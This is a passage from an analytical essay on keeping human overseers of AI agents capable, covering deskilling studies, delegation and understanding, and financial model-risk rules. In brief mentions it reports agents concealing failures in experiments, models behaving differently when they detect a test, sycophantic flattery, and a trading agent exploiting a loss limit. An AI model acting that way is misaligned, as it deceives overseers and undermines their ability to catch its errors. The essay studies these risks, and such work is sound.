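This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they had over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. There was also no comparison group that never used AI.

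Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the tool is gone. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. If the effect does fade, the Polish doctors probably lost a habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma, which they were unlikely to forget in three months after 27 years of practice. The habit might then return if a hospital dropped its AI tool. This helps the landlord less, because the reviewer works with the agent every day and has to notice its errors while using it.

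In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of this may be "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining to the camera. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and the calculator comparison works for skills that nobody needs for checking the tool's work. If the landlord's clerks forget how to schedule painters, little is lost. But they need to know how to rank leaks to judge the agent's rankings, and the agent gets five of those wrong every day.

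### People who never learn the skill

A beginner has no old skill to fall back on. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without help again. People asked more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. Because people chose whether to ask, some of that difference may come from who they were rather than the help. The experiment also covers short-term learning of puzzles, which is very different from working in a repairs office for several years.

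*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's work on a task while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls. The result varies a great deal with how the help is designed. A tool that asks a trainee what she would do before it answers may teach her something that a tool with instant answers does not. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, but it warns that nobody would see it if it were, because the available data record how people use the skills they have and seldom whether they are gaining new ones. The landlord's dashboard, for example, would count how many requests a trainee had cleared, so a trainee who approved everything would score very well.

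*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for the difference in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern associated with AI was linked to slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. A likely explanation is that contests that forbid AI select people who use it to practise more and screen out people who use it instead of practising. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI slowed anyone down. It still suggests that, as a precaution, the landlord should test a future reviewer on old requests with the agent switched off, because two trainees with very different skills can produce the same work with the agent's help.

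### Does overseeing an agent damage the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues put these findings together in a position paper and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve without thinking hard. They then do less of the reasoning that keeps their judgement sharp, which makes them worse at the next approval. The parts of this argument have very different support:

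| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People pay less attention after many approvals | Measured in Anthropic's test |
| Regular use of AI weakens people's own skills | Mixed: a fall in Poland, no clear change in Norway, worse results for puzzle solvers who asked for help |
| Overseeing agents for months has the same effect | An inference from AI assistants and older automation |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | Conjecture |
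| Agents learn which failures their overseers miss | Conjecture, though agents have concealed failures in experiments |

They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak evidence that relying on a model erodes skill, because people's brains may work less during an easier task without losing the ability to do the harder one.

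The most original claim is that careless approvals can make an agent's later training worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they may judge a deployed agent by how often users approve its work. Suppose the landlord's agent ranks 100 risky requests and gets 10 wrong. If the screen quotes each tenant's message in full, the reviewer rejects 8 of the errors and approves 92 rankings. If it shows only a short, confident summary, she rejects 1 and approves 99. A vendor that trains the agent to win approvals will get more short summaries, even though they let through 9 errors instead of 2. The reviewer then sees less of the messages and gets worse at judging them, so her approvals become an even poorer guide for the next round of training.

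A vendor can weaken the reviewer without meaning to, just by treating approval as a sign of success. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and don't report a case of it, but research on sycophancy gives some reason to take it seriously. Flattering models validate people more than other humans would, and users prefer and trust such models more. The vendor can break the loop fairly easily by scoring the agent on later damage claims or on a carefully audited sample. The landlord should ask which of these the vendor uses.

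### Will people adapt, or better systems solve it?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adjust to agents as they did to search engines. They make the good point that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and leaves her to keep track of a whole plan. They also rely on people's own reports of mental decline, which are much weaker evidence. The Norwegian results suggest that at least some effects may pass. But people can also adapt in the wrong direction, as Anthropic's testers did and as users do when they turn off permission requests.

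Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but note that a tired overseer may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can increase her trust. Better screen design also can't make up for a shift that is too long. Mitchell and colleagues say less about tools that take over the checking, such as Anthropic's automated check.

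The hardest objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on the preferences of worn-out overseers won't produce them. But the rules show only that legislators want oversight, not that it works. The objection is also stronger than they allow. Suppose a new version of the landlord's agent makes one error in 10,000 requests instead of five in 1,000. Expected damage falls from €4,000 a day to €80. A reviewer who reads 160 randomly chosen requests a day would meet an error about once every 62 working days and would probably fail to spot it. Yet the tenants would be far better off than if the landlord kept the old agent and reviewers caught 80% of its errors, which would still leave €800 of damage a day.

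The danger is that an update could bring back the agent's old error rate, and someone who has hardly seen a wrong ranking all year would have to notice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely get to practise at work.

### What might keep overseers capable

Mitchell and colleagues collect about twenty measures, including some they propose themselves. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and much of it comes from pilots, factory operators and users of AI advice.

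Having the reviewer record her own ranking before she sees the agent's has some of the most direct support, from the experiments on making people think first. It also records how often she would have disagreed, which an "approve" button doesn't. But if it adds one minute to each three-minute review, she gets through 120 requests a day instead of 160. The method suits agents that stop for approval at a few important points, but it doesn't check the steps they take in between.

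Planted errors, like the fake weapons that airports show to baggage screeners, are better established as a way to measure attention than as a way to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a change of task or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The landlord could avoid most of that problem by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one as soon as they have answered. It should also not base pay on the results, because a reviewer who loses money for every planted error she misses will soon reject anything doubtful, and plumbers will be sent out at night to flats that have no leak.

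The evidence for rotation and breaks is mostly about attention. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Reading tenants' messages is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the limit may be longer for the landlord's reviewer. Alternating review with phone calls to tenants would add little work if somebody has to make those calls anyway. Unlike a break, it might also keep her familiar with what leaks are really like.

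Regular unaided work is the obvious remedy for deskilling. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. Operators at one plant seem to have wanted more manual work, since they switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practice with the AI off, and that audits measure their performance separately with and without it.

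The Polish study suggests that practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. Of the 1,382 examinations it counted after the AI tool arrived, 648, or 47%, were unaided. The doctors were already getting far more such practice than most employers would pay for, and their unaided results still fell. Perhaps they would have fallen further without that practice. But Bainbridge stressed that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. The landlord could supply the feedback by having each reviewer rank 20 old requests a week without the agent and then showing her what happened in those flats.

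The advice to separate the reviewer from whoever gains by approval is based more on common sense about incentives than on experiments with agents. The landlord can do this by having the reviewer report to the person who handles damage claims instead of the person judged on how quickly requests close. The woman with four flats can't, because she is the deployer, the reviewer and the person who saves money when no plumber is sent. She can at least decide what to do about each message before she looks at the agent's answer.

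## How well people must understand a field before delegating in it

Deciding first and then looking at the agent's answer works for the woman with four flats because she knows something about leaks. It wouldn't work for her tax return, because she would have no answer of her own to compare with the agent's.

Domain understanding means knowing a field well enough to judge whether a result in it is right, including when conditions change. A plumber, for example, can judge whether a leak has been properly fixed. People often confuse domain understanding with understanding the agent, which means knowing how the agent reaches its results and where it tends to fail. An engineer at the vendor may know that the agent gives too little weight to the word "drip" without knowing why water near a light fitting is dangerous. Some results can be checked without either kind of knowledge. A tenant who knows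 nothing about pipes or software can see that her ceiling has stopped dripping, though she can't tell whether the repair will last.

### Brunnermeier's definition

The economist Markus Brunnermeier offers an unusually exact definition of understanding. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August, holds that someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if no further correct detail would change their answer. A footnote gives the formal version, in which a question specifies three things:

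- *a*, the quantity to be determined
- *I*, the set of changes under which the answer must still hold
- *ε*, the tolerance within which two answers count as the same

A picture of the world *M* amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement *M′* and every change *i* in *I*,

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a cook at the seaside boils her eggs for ten minutes. The quantity is the time an egg needs to set hard, the changes are the different pans and stoves she might use at home, and the tolerance is one minute. A chemist could tell her how egg proteins set, but the answer would still be ten minutes, so she understands the question. Then she rents a cabin at 3,000 metres. Air pressure, which she never had to think about before, is lower there, so water boils at about 90°C and the eggs need more than a minute longer. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but she no longer understands the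 question because the set of changes now includes altitude.

The definition doesn't require knowing details that would never change a decision. The landlord's reviewer, for example, doesn't need to know how a copper pipe corrodes if she would send a plumber tonight either way. But Brunnermeier points out that nothing can finally confirm someone's claim to understand, though a new detail can refute it. The cook would feel just as sure about the ten minutes on her first morning in the cabin as she did at home.

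### AlphaGo's move 37

Under asymmetric information, one side knows facts that the other doesn't, but both could discuss them. If a plumber has seen behind the wall and knows that a pipe is about to fail, a clerk who doesn't know this will understand as soon as he tells her. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, one side can predict the other, but the other can't follow the first side's concepts and keeps misreading it, so telling it the facts wouldn't help.

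His main example is the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. They had all the information, since they could see every stone on the board, but they lacked the patterns that AlphaGo had learned, partly by playing against itself, and used to value the move. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and once the commentators had worked out why, the asymmetry between them and the program disappeared.

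The example fits the definition a little loosely, since AlphaGo showed that it understood the board, which isn't quite the same as understanding Lee. Go also has fixed rules and a winner within hours, so the experts soon learned that they had been wrong. If the landlord's agent ranks a leak as routine for a reason nobody can follow, the reviewer can't tell whether the ranking is an insight like move 37 or a mistake. She could ask the agent, but Brunnermeier warns that a model's account of its reasoning is one more output and may not describe what produced the answer. She would learn more by resending the message with "drip" changed to "trickle" and checking whether the ranking changes.

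Most of the agent's known errors are blunders. It underrates drips because it understands less about leaks than an experienced clerk, and Brunnermeier says that an erratic black box understands nothing. He presents asymmetric understanding as an extreme scenario worth preparing for, mostly because of what it could do to markets and central banks. Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) called the paper "heavy on the philosophical" and found that the central bankers there were more concerned with nearer-term effects.

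### Four things a delegator has to do

The argument that people must understand a field before they delegate in it goes roughly like this:

1. To delegate responsibly, a person must be able to specify the task, notice when it goes wrong, take over, and answer for the result.
2. Each of these requires knowledge of the field.
3. So nobody should delegate in a field they don't understand.

Specifying a task is harder than it looks, because someone who doesn't know the field may leave out something important. A landlord who knew nothing about leaks, for example, might tell the agent to put the largest ones first, which would place a cupful of water in a fuse box at the bottom of the list despite the danger.

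There is some evidence that knowing a subject helps people notice when AI output is flawed. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) reviewed studies of researchers who use language models, and the skill those studies mentioned most often was knowing the subject well enough to oversee the output. The review concludes that people without this knowledge may accept work that is plausible but flawed. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) suggests why. A novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician looks at whether it gets the urgency right. Similarly, a novice at the landlord might be reassured by a polite and detailed reply that fails to treat a tenant's imminent flood as urgent.

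Taking over requires even more knowledge, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. Anyone who answers for the result must also be able to explain it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data analysis with an agent. Expertise made more difference to whether the result was valid and they could defend it than to whether it looked finished. The experts broke up the plan, steered the agent and questioned what it produced, while the novices pasted and accepted. A study of 20 people doing one task can't establish how large the effect is, but it gives managers a reason not to judge delegated work by how complete it looks.

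The second premise is too strong. A tenant can specify "no water coming through the ceiling" without knowing any plumbing, and managers routinely set goals for work they couldn't do themselves. Tomašev and colleagues describe AI systems that work similarly, with a "manager" program that learns to set useful goals for a "worker" program without mastering the worker's individual actions. The argument is much stronger when applied to noticing failure and taking over, but even then it doesn't follow that the delegator must personally have the knowledge.

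### The patient who trusts a surgeon

A patient who needs a new hip can do little more than say that she wants to walk without pain. She can't tell a good incision from a bad one, she will be unconscious during the operation, and she couldn't safely take over from the surgeon. If people had to be able to judge, monitor and take over work before they could responsibly delegate it, hardly anyone could responsibly have an operation.

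The usual reply is that other people supply the understanding she lacks. Examiners tested the surgeon before licensing, colleagues review the surgeon's complications, and the hospital has to pay if the surgeon is negligent, so it has a reason to choose its surgeons carefully. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding, and writes in his slides that "it is enough to trust someone who understands". Collective understanding requires that at least one person understands each part of the problem, and that institutions can evaluate performance, detect failures and impose consequences.

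This seems right, and it changes the question from whether the delegator understands to whether anyone in the system does. It also sets a condition that deployers of agents can easily fail. The landlord's reviewer, the vendor's engineers and the laboratory may together know enough to predict which leaks the agent will get wrong. But suppose the landlord assumes that the vendor tested the agent on leaks, the vendor assumes that the laboratory tested the model on urgent messages, and the laboratory expects every customer to test it for their own purposes. Then each relies on someone else's testing, and nobody has checked how the agent handles leaks. The patient has better grounds for trusting her surgeon, because a senior colleague watched the surgeon operate before she did so alone.

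The reply also gets weaker as delegation spreads. One landlord can hand over its rankings and still hire a reviewer who learned the work elsewhere, but if every landlord does so, reviewers will have nowhere to learn it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes two ways the supply of such reviewers could shrink. Juniors no longer do the routine work that used to turn them into experts, and experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. This is a theoretical model, and measurements of lost skill so far are mixed. Still, a field can probably function with delegators who don't understand it for much longer than it can function without training people who do.

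### When checking is cheap, and when it means doing the work again

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished one in a minute or two. Similarly, the landlord's weekly timetable for 40 plumbers is difficult to draw up, but a clerk can quickly confirm that nobody is in two places at once. To check a ranking of leaks, however, the reviewer has to read the tenants' messages and rank the leaks herself, which takes about as much work as the original ranking. A decision such as whether to replace the pipes now or in ten years is even harder to check, because nobody can see whether it was right until long afterwards.

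A result can be trustworthy even though nobody understands it, if it is easy enough to check. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao's phrase "proof indigestion" for what happens when AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them. A computer can confirm every step of such a proof, so mathematicians know the theorem is true, but nobody can explain why or what it suggests about the next problem.

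A check that is quick for one item may still take a long time for all of them. Suppose a person needs an hour to write a repair specification and three minutes to check one. Checking the 8 that staff used to write in a day took 24 minutes, but checking 400 a day from an agent would take 20 hours. Brunnermeier expects this reversal wherever AI makes it almost free to produce things.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking it. The landlord's tasks would fit their four zones roughly as follows:

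| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": the plumbers' timetable | "Runaway risk": a 30-year plan for replacing pipes |
| Hard to automate | "Human artisan": mending the leak | "Pure tacit": calming two neighbours who blame each other for it |

In their account, AI spread first where people could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect companies to move into the runaway risk zone anyway, because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm. This prediction is untested, but the same incentive leads a vendor to leave out an easy safety question when somebody else pays for the damage.

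Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task that is hard to check until someone can verify each piece, and only then delegating the pieces. Instead of asking the agent for a ranking, the landlord could ask it whether the message mentions water, whether the water is running, and whether anything electrical is nearby. A clerk can compare three short answers with the message in seconds, and a fixed rule can turn them into a ranking. This would make checking easier, but someone who understands leaks has to choose the questions and write the rule. The overall conclusion can also be wrong even when each answer is right, as with the eleven small leaks that hid a failing main pipe.

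### How much understanding is enough

The amount of understanding a deployer needs should depend on what it would prevent. A simple estimate is

value of understanding = errors × (share an expert catches − share a novice catches) × lasting damage per error.

The landlord's riskiest 160 requests contain three errors a day. Suppose an expert reviewer catches 80% of them and a novice 20%. The first row below is that case, and each of the others changes one thing about it:

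| Task, with three errors a day | Novice catches | Expert catches | Lasting damage per error | Value of the expert's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking risky leaks | 20% | 80% | €800 | €1,440 a day |
| Booking painters (lower stakes) | 20% | 80% | €20 | €36 a day |
| Paying invoices, where contractors refund €760 of every €800 overpaid (reversible) | 20% | 80% | €40 | €72 a day |
| Sending plumbers to the right address (cheap to check) | 75% | 80% | €800 | €120 a day |

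If an expert costs €100 a day more than a novice, she is clearly worth it for leaks, barely worth it for addresses, and not worth it for the other two. So people need to understand a field better before delegating in it when the stakes are higher, the damage is harder to undo, or checking costs more.

In practice, that suggests something like the following:

- Where a mistake is cheap or easy to reverse, the landlord needs only someone who will hear about it and put it right.
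- Where a mistake is costly but easy to spot, the landlord needs to know what to check, and a novice can do the checking.
- Where the damage lasts and checking means doing the work again, somebody who can do the work without the agent should be in place before it starts, and the landlord should have measured how many errors she catches.
- Where nobody the landlord can call on understands the question, such as whether a crack means that the building is moving, it should find a structural engineer before it lets an agent decide anything.

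Tomašev and colleagues grade an agent's permissions in a similar way. They would give it standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes fields, they would give it access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. But Brunnermeier observes that "authorization presupposes understanding", so someone who approves an action she can't follow becomes liable for it without gaining any control over it. An approval step therefore belongs in the third group above only if the approver could have made the decision herself.

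A weakness of the formula is that filling in the numbers also takes knowledge of the field. A landlord who didn't know that a blocked boiler flue can kill might put "the boiler smells a bit odd" in the same category as painting jobs. Averages also work badly when a mistake could kill someone, because no saving on painters makes up for a death. Someone who knows the field therefore has to sort the tasks, even if most of them then need no expert.

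### Can a good track record replace understanding?

Many people would say this requirement is too strict, because we constantly rely on things we don't understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but its mechanism remained unknown until 1971. Doctors had seen that it worked, and Brunnermeier accepts that this was enough, since the discovery didn't change how they prescribed it. Employers judge clerks by their references and results, and an agent that has handled 365,000 repair requests in a year with a known error rate has a longer record than any clerk. Responding at the same meeting in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan also asks whether people are any easier to explain or control than AI is.

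An agent's track record is good evidence of how it will perform under the conditions where it earned that record. Suppose the landlord's agent has worked through two mild winters. Its record covers hundreds of thousands of messages, but hardly any come from a week when pipes were freezing all over the city. In a hard frost, "no water in the kitchen" may mean that a pipe is about to burst, whereas in July it usually meant a closed valve. In Brunnermeier's terms, frost is one of the changes under which the answer has to hold, and someone who understands pipes can see before the frost arrives that the record doesn't cover it.

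Brunnermeier gives three reasons why a trial works for a drug but not for an AI agent:

| Property of a drug | How an agent differs |
|---|---|
| It is stable, so the result of a trial stays valid | The vendor can update the agent overnight, and the record then belongs to a different system |
| It can't influence its own trial | Some models have behaved differently in experiments when they detected signs of a test |
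| It acts in a limited number of ways | New tools and abilities let the agent do things nobody tested |

The second difference is the least certain in practice. As Brunnermeier says, those experiments were designed to bring out such behaviour and don't show how common it is in ordinary use. The first difference is already routine, and a landlord can deal with part of it by running each new version on old requests.

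Ordinary experience is a poor guide to rare harms. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill. Similarly, if an agent has shut off the gas 1,000 times without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high if a failure could kill someone.

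An agent's record can also mislead because of the tasks it covers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy work. The landlord might create the same problem by accident if staff always handled the riskiest requests. The 840 less risky requests contain two errors a day, a rate of 0.24%, while the riskiest 160 contain three, a rate of 1.9%. If the agent later took over the riskiest requests, its error rate on them would be about eight times what its record suggested.

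Rajan argues more convincingly that people have ways of living with what they can't explain. In finance, they demand collateral, make decision-makers share in the losses, supervise them, and limit how large any one of them can grow. An agent has no money to lose, but its deployer does. Limits on damage also work whether or not anyone understands the decision that caused it. The landlord could fit its oldest buildings with sensors that turn off the water when they detect a leak. The sensors would reduce the damage from a bad ranking in a hard frost as well as in a mild winter, but someone who knows the buildings would have to decide where to put them.

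## Finance: delegating decisions that move money

Long before AI agents, banks relied on calculations that few of their managers could follow. The director in charge of lending usually couldn't rebuild the statistical model used to decide who got a loan. Finance therefore already has rules about who has to understand a model and who answers when it goes wrong. Agents make those rules harder to apply because they act on their own conclusions, and a mistaken payment can become unrecoverable within minutes.

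### What agents do in finance

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites a global survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI to some extent. Mills reports that more than half of firms had piloted or deployed agents, which had hardly appeared in similar surveys two years earlier. Most of these agents had narrow tasks and a person overseeing them.

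Firms that deal with the public use AI most often for customer support. Mills describes a compliance agent that investigates a suspicious transfer and drafts the report, which an analyst approves before it goes to the authorities. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that US examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. In trading, automated programs already supply most of the offers to buy and sell, but many follow fixed rules and are not AI agents. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice, and few of them realise they would have no formal route to compensation.

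In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of UK financial firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because they had bought it from someone else, and 34% said they understood it completely. Only 2% of AI uses at the time involved fully autonomous decisions.

Mills points out that existing payment rules assume a person approves each payment. Suppose a customer lets her agent spend up to £60 on a train ticket to Cardiff, and it buys one for £160. UK banks normally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but she did authorise the agent to buy a ticket. Payment companies are building digital tokens that carry the customer's spending limit, which would block the £160 purchase. In the United States, lawmakers have already raised reports of outside agents taking unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes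 to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

### Model-risk guidance in the United States

In April 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the models banks use to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It asked banks to check that each model was based on sound concepts and to subject it to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed.

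The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and kept two of its ideas. Someone who challenges a model needs expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The model's developer isn't independent, and a junior analyst who finds a flaw but can't delay the launch lacks the standing. Banks should also compare a model's estimates with what happened. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 320 do, either the model was wrong or conditions have changed.

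One of Brunnermeier's examples shows what an informed critic can add to such comparisons. A trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates may learn to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall. Its results look excellent until rates rise. Someone who knows the history of bond markets can ask about rising rates before that happens.

The other example concerns value-at-risk, a common limit on trading losses. A 99% daily limit looks at the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Suppose a trading agent finds a strategy that earns €10,000 on 99.5% of days and loses €5 million on the rest. The average result is

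0.995 × €10,000 − 0.005 × €5,000,000 = −€15,050 a day,

but the limit never registers the loss, because it happens on fewer than one day in 100. The agent has obeyed its instructions and will probably show a profit for months. A critic who knows how traders hide rare losses would ask what happens on the worst day.

The revised guidance doesn't require anyone to ask an agent's developer these questions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", though regulators still expect banks to cover them in their general risk management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that this leaves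 bankers to sort out agents for themselves.

The exclusion is defensible. A credit model estimates the same thing every time, so a bank can compare its estimates with actual defaults. A payment agent takes a series of steps that depend on the inputs it receives, and it may not produce a single estimate that the bank can compare with an outcome. But effective challenge would still work well for agents, because a bank can find someone who knows payments, gains nothing from the launch and has the power to stop it.

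On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that risk depends on factors such as how much a failure would matter, whether it could be reversed and how freely the system can act. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers but does not fix controls for any of them. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may look for records that let the bank reconstruct an agent's important actions, and for ways to suspend the agent and reverse any harm it causes.

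The framework creates no new requirements. A US bank that lets an agent move money should therefore expect questions about the agent's limits, records and off switch, but no rule defines which answers are good enough.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

British regulators also hold individual managers accountable. Since 2016, each senior manager of a UK bank has had a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but only if it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

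The TSB case is a useful precedent for banks that buy agents from vendors. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he hadn't done enough to make sure the bank supervised its supplier, and that the supplier's assurance that it was ready needed closer scrutiny. He had to find out whether the supplier had good grounds for what it told him, though nobody expected him to understand every line of the software.

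Mills concludes that this regime still applies when firms use agents. He reports that no firm asked for a different model of accountability, but firms want to know how to comply as they automate more. His review describes five roles for people: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool and makes the decision herself, while an observer sets limits in advance and watches the results. If the agent pays a fraudster, a manager whose staff are only observers can't point to a careful decision about that payment, so her reasonable steps have to be in the permissions, the tests and the monitoring.

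Mills argues that saying a person is "in the loop" isn't enough. The firm has to know what that person should do, what she sees, when she can intervene, how the firm records her objections and who hears them. This is good advice but not a rule, since the review only makes recommendations to the FCA's board. The relevant one is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules accordingly. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says it expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI, and that a publication on good and poor practice should follow later in 2026.

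HM Treasury has two "AI Champions", from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, to advise it on high-impact uses of AI and talk to regulators (JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*). Their role is more about adoption than about who is accountable for failures.

The British approach gives one person a strong reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. But if the bank gives her the title without the power to delay the launch, she could take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent. The American idea of effective challenge helps because it requires critics who know the subject and can force a change. Since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has combined the two in principles that ask banks to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk.

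### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't work out what its software was doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In the preceding days, technicians had installed code for a new type of order, replacing a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. They missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When the new orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old function. That function was supposed to check when each customer's order had been filled and then stop,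 but a change to the program in 2005 had disabled the check, so it kept sending smaller orders to the market.

The program turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before trading opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined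 the company $12 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

The program followed fixed rules and Knight's engineers could read all of its code, but being able to read a system doesn't mean that people can diagnose it while it loses $10 million a minute. The engineers would have had to remember a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier. A much simpler control could have stopped the program almost at once, without any diagnosis. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that would have found millions of orders leaving for 212 arriving.

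That check would help less with many AI agents. Knight's program repeated one obvious mistake very fast, whereas an agent fooled by a fraudster might pay 30 plausible invoices in a month, at the usual speed and for the usual amounts. Agents built on language models are also much slower than trading programs, which gives staff more time to notice a problem, but only if they are monitoring the agent. Knight's case is not evidence of how often automated trading fails, since it is famous because it went so badly.

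The failure also exposes a gap in the American guidance of April 2026, whose definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory behind it. Even if Knight had been a bank, the guidance would probably not have covered its order program, as it does not cover AI agents.

### Why prices could become harder to read

Knight's losses came from one firm's software, whereas Brunnermeier considers what happens when many traders use AI that humans can't follow. He calls his policy ideas speculative and expects the benefits of AI in finance, such as cheaper advice and better fraud detection, to outweigh the risks.

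His argument starts from the fact that people learn from prices. Suppose everyone knows that traders will pay €2 more for a share in a bakery chain for each 1% increase in the profits they expect. If the price rises by €6, an outsider can infer that someone expects profits to be 3% higher, even if she never hears the news behind the rise. She can do this only because she knows how traders turn news into prices. If the buyers are AI agents whose reasoning nobody can follow, the €6 rise might reflect higher expected profits or several agents reacting to each other. The price may still contain information about profits, but she can't extract it.

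This would also make markets less stable. When a price falls for no good reason, some traders usually buy because they expect it to recover, and their buying slows the fall. A trader who can't tell why the price fell is less likely to buy. Even if she is right that the shares are cheap, the agents may push the price lower still, and she may run out of money before it recovers. Some traders might leave the market, so there would be fewer buyers the next time a price fell.

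Markets were already hard to interpret before AI agents, though. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Brunnermeier acknowledges that AI could make such events easier to explain. He doesn't measure whether prices have become less informative, and he calls for research to find out. His scenario also assumes that trading agents understand the market better than people do, but erratic agents without that understanding could make prices just as confusing.

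### Circuit breakers and a market for humans

Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move to give people time to work out what is happening. They have a good record. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause in one important market was enough to stop the fall in prices there.

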